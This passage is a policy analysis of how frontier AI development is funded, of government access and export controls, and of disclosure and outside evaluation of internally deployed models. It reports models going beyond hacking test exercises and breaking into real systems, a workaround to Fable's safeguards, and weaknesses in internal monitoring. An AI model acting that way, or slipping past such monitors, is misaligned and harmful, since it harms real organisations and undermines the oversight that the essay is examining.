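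Share of output is also a generous measure, because the economy is much larger today and the same share of it buys far more. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five years. Even adjusted for inflation since 2008, that is less than one year of the base-case compute bill.

Both programmes also ended. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for each rose quickly and then fell quickly, and each had a single clear goal that marked when the work was done. A developer racing to build ever better AI has no such end point, and it may have signed data-centre leases that outlast a government's willingness to pay for them.

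Energy research may be a better comparison for AI than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The government was the customer for those two projects, while private companies were meant to buy new energy technology. If Congress saw AI as mainly a commercial technology, it might spend no more than it did on energy research, which would cover only about half the base-case cost. It might spend much more if it saw AI as a weapon.

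### Why automated research could bring in state money

Harris and Harris, who run the AI security firm Gladstone AI, argue for treating AI as a weapon. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including staff at AI developers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They expect AI systems to do most or all AI research soon, with millions of AI agents working much faster than people. The first country to reach superintelligence could then gain a decisive, perhaps permanent, military advantage. A government that believed this would not want to leave the work to companies that might run out of money.

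They also think private developers cannot protect their models from Chinese spies. Keeping the best models off the market would give outsiders fewer chances to copy or misuse them, so a government worried about security might forbid a developer to sell them. The government would then have to replace the lost revenue if it wanted the research to continue.

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by about 2026 or 2027 US officials would be asking whether the country needed an "AGI Manhattan Project". A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project in November 2024. By 2026 the administration was treating the strongest models as a security concern, as Aschenbrenner expected, but it responded by controlling access to them rather than paying for their development.

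Governments have little reason to fund AI development while private investors are already paying for it. OpenAI's forecast compute spending and Anthropic's contract costs through 2030 add up to about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $260 billion a year over five years. By Berg and Ho's count, that is about the same share of the economy as NASA received at its peak. Governments would have more reason to pay if private money ran out or security rules prevented developers from earning a return.

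Berg and Ho's estimates suggest that a national project would not need much more money than the private sector already spends. They calculated that matching NASA's peak share of the economy would take $244 billion a year in 2025, roughly in line with the growth in US companies' spending on Nvidia's AI hardware. The main gain would come from combining the companies' chips, which could give the largest project four to five times as much compute. They assumed ample political support, which is one of the main points in doubt.

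Voters might object to funding AI companies. Gertz and Kilcrease cite a poll in which 57% of Americans said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% said the opposite. Secrecy would make public approval less important. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project "essentially a blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The project's final cost was about 15 times an early estimate. But spending on the scale AI companies need would be difficult to hide.

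A government takeover could also slow the research it was meant to protect. Harris and Harris say that many researchers at American developers are Chinese citizens, and that a project requiring security clearances could lose them. They also note that data centres rely on Chinese components, which could take years to replace.

### Control without funding

The US government got many of the benefits of a national project in 2026 without paying for one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asked officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models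 qualified.

The order does not pay developers for this access. It directs officials to look for existing grant money that could fund AI tools for finding software flaws, but provides no new money. The order also says its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

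Ten days later the government issued the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred only foreign nationals, including those in the United States, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

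According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. These claims are specific enough for others to test, but Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to make them.

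Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use. That is an opinion, and the government did have a reported security flaw to investigate. Whatever its motive, the government showed that it could take only days to stop a developer from selling its best model.

To strengthen its relationship with the government, Anthropic promised earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government research. It did not report receiving any money in return. Anthropic was therefore supporting government research with compute that its customers had helped pay for.

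In June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made a similar argument about the June order.

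The restrictions divided the administration's allies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that they departed from the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said competition between developers had driven much of AI's rapid progress. Other executives accepted a role for government but wanted clear rules. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value developers less if the government could delay their best products.

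If Kedrosky is right, the government could drive away the private money that lets it avoid paying for AI. Anthropic's successful listing showed that this had not happened by November, but the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. A permanent ban on selling the best models would test investors much more severely and give developers a stronger claim to public money.

### Depending on one buyer

A government that paid for most of a developer's compute would probably ask for more than early access. The Pentagon has already asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would rarely decline an instruction, according to documents that a news outlet obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Harris and Harris would go further and put superintelligence under a chain of command like the one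 for nuclear weapons.

A developer with many customers can refuse some of these demands. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered an end to the company's government contracts, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI said its agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

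Anthropic could withstand the dispute because businesses provided most of its income, which kept growing quickly after Trump's order. A developer that relied on the government to pay its whole $60 billion compute bill would have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or find another source of money almost immediately.

The government's bargaining power also depends on how many developers it can choose from. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI offered similar models. If the government paid for a single national project and other developers fell behind, it would lose that choice. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a provider that becomes too big to fail can weaken the government's ability to protect its interests. The government might then have to keep paying even if the project was late, expensive or unsafe.

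A developer could depend less on the government by combining state money with sales. Suppose the government pays $30 billion of the base-case bill, and customers pay the other $30 billion for the use of 0.6 gigawatts. If the government withdrew, the developer could replace the state money by selling another 0.6 gigawatts, if demand held up. A developer that had closed its customer business would have to find buyers for 1.2 gigawatts, with no sales staff and perhaps no model that the government would let it sell.

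## What outsiders lose if developers stop needing customers

Anthropic's business customers gave it the means to refuse the Pentagon's terms. They also have some power over Anthropic, because they learn about its models by using them and it loses money if they leave. Outsiders can restrain a developer only if they notice a problem and the developer loses something by ignoring it. They are less likely to notice problems if the developer withholds its best model, and if it also no longer needs revenue from customers, it loses little when they object.

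### How customers and investors restrain a developer

| Restraint | Developer keeps its best model but sells weaker ones | Developer no longer needs customers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers leave after failures | Works for models on sale, and for internal failures that become public | Disappears |
| Businesses demand security | Works for the models they buy | Disappears |
| Users and outside testers find faults | Works for models on sale | Works only if the developer lets testers in |
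| Developers publish test results at release | Works for models on sale | Depends on the law or the developer's choice |
| Listed companies disclose material risks | Continues | Continues while the public holds shares |

In 2026, complaints from customers and critics led Anthropic to make Fable's hidden restriction on AI research visible, but also to loosen its safeguards, so outside pressure did not always lead to more safety. If only Anthropic's staff had used the model, outsiders would probably have had no say in either decision.

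Gertz and Kilcrease compare how much safety different types of customer demand. Established businesses demand a lot, especially in regulated industries, where a faulty AI system could damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. Their security staff also watch for unusual behaviour. If businesses remain the largest market, developers may compete to show that their models are reliable.

Consumers demand less safety than businesses do. They may worry about someone stealing their own data, but much less about a model that makes cyberattacks easier. Governments are even more cautious than businesses and bear more of the harm from a catastrophe, although they may also press developers to relax safeguards for military or police work. A model for internal use has no outside buyer to demand safety. A developer that moves its compute from serving business customers to its own research therefore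 gives up some of the customers who care most about safety.

Outside testers can find faults that a developer missed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise and published its concerns in August 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers can examine an unreleased model this way only if the developer gives them access.

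A release also gives testers a fixed version to examine. Kwon and Casper point out that customers want stable products, while a developer can keep retraining an internal model on its own code and connecting it to new tools. Results from testing an internal model in January may be a poor guide to what it can do in March.

Developers sometimes publish results for models they are not selling. Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the unreleased Model 2. But without a release, a developer has no regular occasion to publish and no customers waiting for the results.

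Disclosure to shareholders depends less on sales. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that listed companies' filings with the US securities regulator could alert outsiders to dangerous internal models. But these filings are meant to inform investors, so a company might not have to disclose a small risk of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. OpenAI is also not yet listed.

### Safeguards when only staff use a model

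A developer has less reason to build safeguards against misuse if it trusts everyone who can use the model. In 2025, Stix and colleagues considered it plausible that developers would run internal systems with "minimal scrutiny, incomplete guardrails", but said there was no public evidence either way. Kwon and Casper report that developers often use internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal models can also have permissions that no customer's model would get, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs.

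The evidence since then is mixed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before many of its staff could use it. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic's August disclosures included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

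Anthropic argues in its August report that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through customers' use.

Developers have their own reasons to prevent such failures. A misaligned model could sabotage a developer's research, and a thief could give a stolen model to a competitor. But a developer would bear only part of the harm from a serious accident, so it may spend less on safeguards than the public would want.

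### A lead that nobody outside can see

Stix and colleagues also fear that very fast automated research inside one company could let it build up economic and political power unnoticed, and could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Governments, competitors and voters judge AI mainly by the models they can use. If research has sped up and the best model on sale is six months old, a government might prepare for cyberattacks far weaker than those the newest models could carry out.

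If a developer withholds a model instead of selling it, other companies and governments can't use its abilities. The small group of staff and executives with access could use those abilities for their own ends. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are.

No source documents a company using a hidden lead to gain political power. Developers' leads in 2026 lasted months at most, which would limit what any of them could do before a competitor caught up. The concern grows if automated research lengthens those leads. The US framework for government access before release may not help if a developer only uses a model internally and never releases it.

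### How selling can make AI less safe

Losing customers would also remove some dangers. Competition for sales can lead developers to release models before testing them properly, a risk that Gertz and Kilcrease say has dominated discussion of AI markets and security. A developer without customers could spend longer on testing, and fewer people would have the chance to misuse a dangerous model. Safeguards would still matter, because staff might misuse the model and thieves might steal it.

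But a developer that withholds a model to speed up its research still competes with other developers. It may be under less pressure to release models and more pressure to train the next one. Developers that need customers can also be cautious. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after their models misbehaved. Both companies were selling models at the time.

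Customers are also poor judges of rare disasters. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Five hundred companies each gain $1 million a year from using it, and each would bear a ten-thousandth of the harm, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Every company gains by using the model, although their combined gain of $500 million is only half the expected harm. A company that stopped using it would still be exposed to the risk created by the other 499.

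Even cautious buyers may lack the information they need. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, developers publish test results without a common format and seem to write them mainly for technical specialists. It is also unclear who would be liable if someone misused a model. Some large insurers have begun excluding AI from general liability policies because they cannot estimate the risk.

Customers therefore do more to prevent faults that they meet often and that harm them directly, such as unreliable answers or leaks of their own data, than to prevent catastrophes. For catastrophic risks, outsiders would probably lose more from seeing less of the models than from losing customers' bargaining power.

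### What the law requires for models that are never sold

Laws can require developers to disclose some of what a release would otherwise reveal. The table shows how three sets of rules treat internal models, according to Kwon and Casper and to Charnock and colleagues. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
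|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes, for models with a link to New York | Disputed |
| Regular reporting | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | General safety framework, with a detailed report only for models placed on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use. New York adds a register of developers, while California protects employees who work on such risks and report concerns.

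Kwon and Casper find large gaps in both laws. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check. The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, so many small changes could add up to a much more capable system without requiring one. The public gets a report on a specific model only when the developer makes that model available to others.

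New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer funded by investors rather than customers could fall outside them, however capable its models were.

A company's published framework may also commit it to little. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct, complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contained no binding provisions on internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz also notes that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much of state AI law.

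Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models. Kwon and Casper think it generally does, because the Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". They argue that its exemption for scientific research does not cover work on commercial models. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls the question open. Anyone arguing against coverage can point to that exemption and to another for research and testing before a system is placed on the market or put into service.

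The code of practice for the EU AI Act lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But even if the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally, European regulators would mostly see the developer's general policies and its reports of serious incidents. They would not receive the detailed account of a model's abilities that they get when a developer sells the model.

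Regulators can request more information under some of these rules, but they first need to know that a model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale.

### A proposal for disclosing internal use

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of questions for developers to answer about models that do sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data. The questions cover the models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They also apply to models that customers can buy, because outsiders who can buy a model still learn little about what it does inside the company.

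They would start with four questions that they think would reveal a lot at little cost to developers:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in areas that matter for safety?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

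Regular answers to the second question would make it harder to hide a growing lead. Answers to the fourth would show how much control people still have over automated research. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

The longer list also includes the share of internal inference that runs on these models. This figure would help outsiders follow the automation of research, but it would not show how a developer divides its compute between research and customers. Publishing such figures could lead competitors to speed up their own research, so Charnock and colleagues would let developers report some of them privately.

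The proposal's main weakness is that outsiders could not easily check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead, because their written statements could later count against them. That risk deters a developer only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and discovery is less likely when outsiders cannot use the model.

Governments could require disclosure in return for things developers need even without customers. Stix and colleagues suggest offering help with energy and security in exchange for information about internal systems, and Gertz and Kilcrease would attach basic safety conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure.

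### How much outsiders can check now

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much an outside group can learn with the developer's permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and asked only for minor changes.

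Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They had less confidence in its safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could judge the company's argument and saw more than the public did, but they could not investigate whether the report was accurate or complete.

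METR had much more access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, saw data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. The estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in pace, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests.

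Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. A developer that relied on a research lead instead of sales would have even more reason to redact such evidence. METR's pilot study earlier that year at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had few important redactions, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

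The extra access did let METR question one of Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outside reviewers also depend on a company to find the relevant records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company later noticed, while gathering material for METR, that this search had missed some transcripts, and then found a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR's involvement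 helped reveal the fourth case, but METR could not have known from outside that the missed transcripts existed.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has close social ties to AI companies' employees. METR's critical findings suggest that those ties have not stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic. The objection about authority remains, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its supervisors away.

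Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks checking companies' claims is premature because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. The redactions in METR's November study largely prevented that, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for some of its most important findings.
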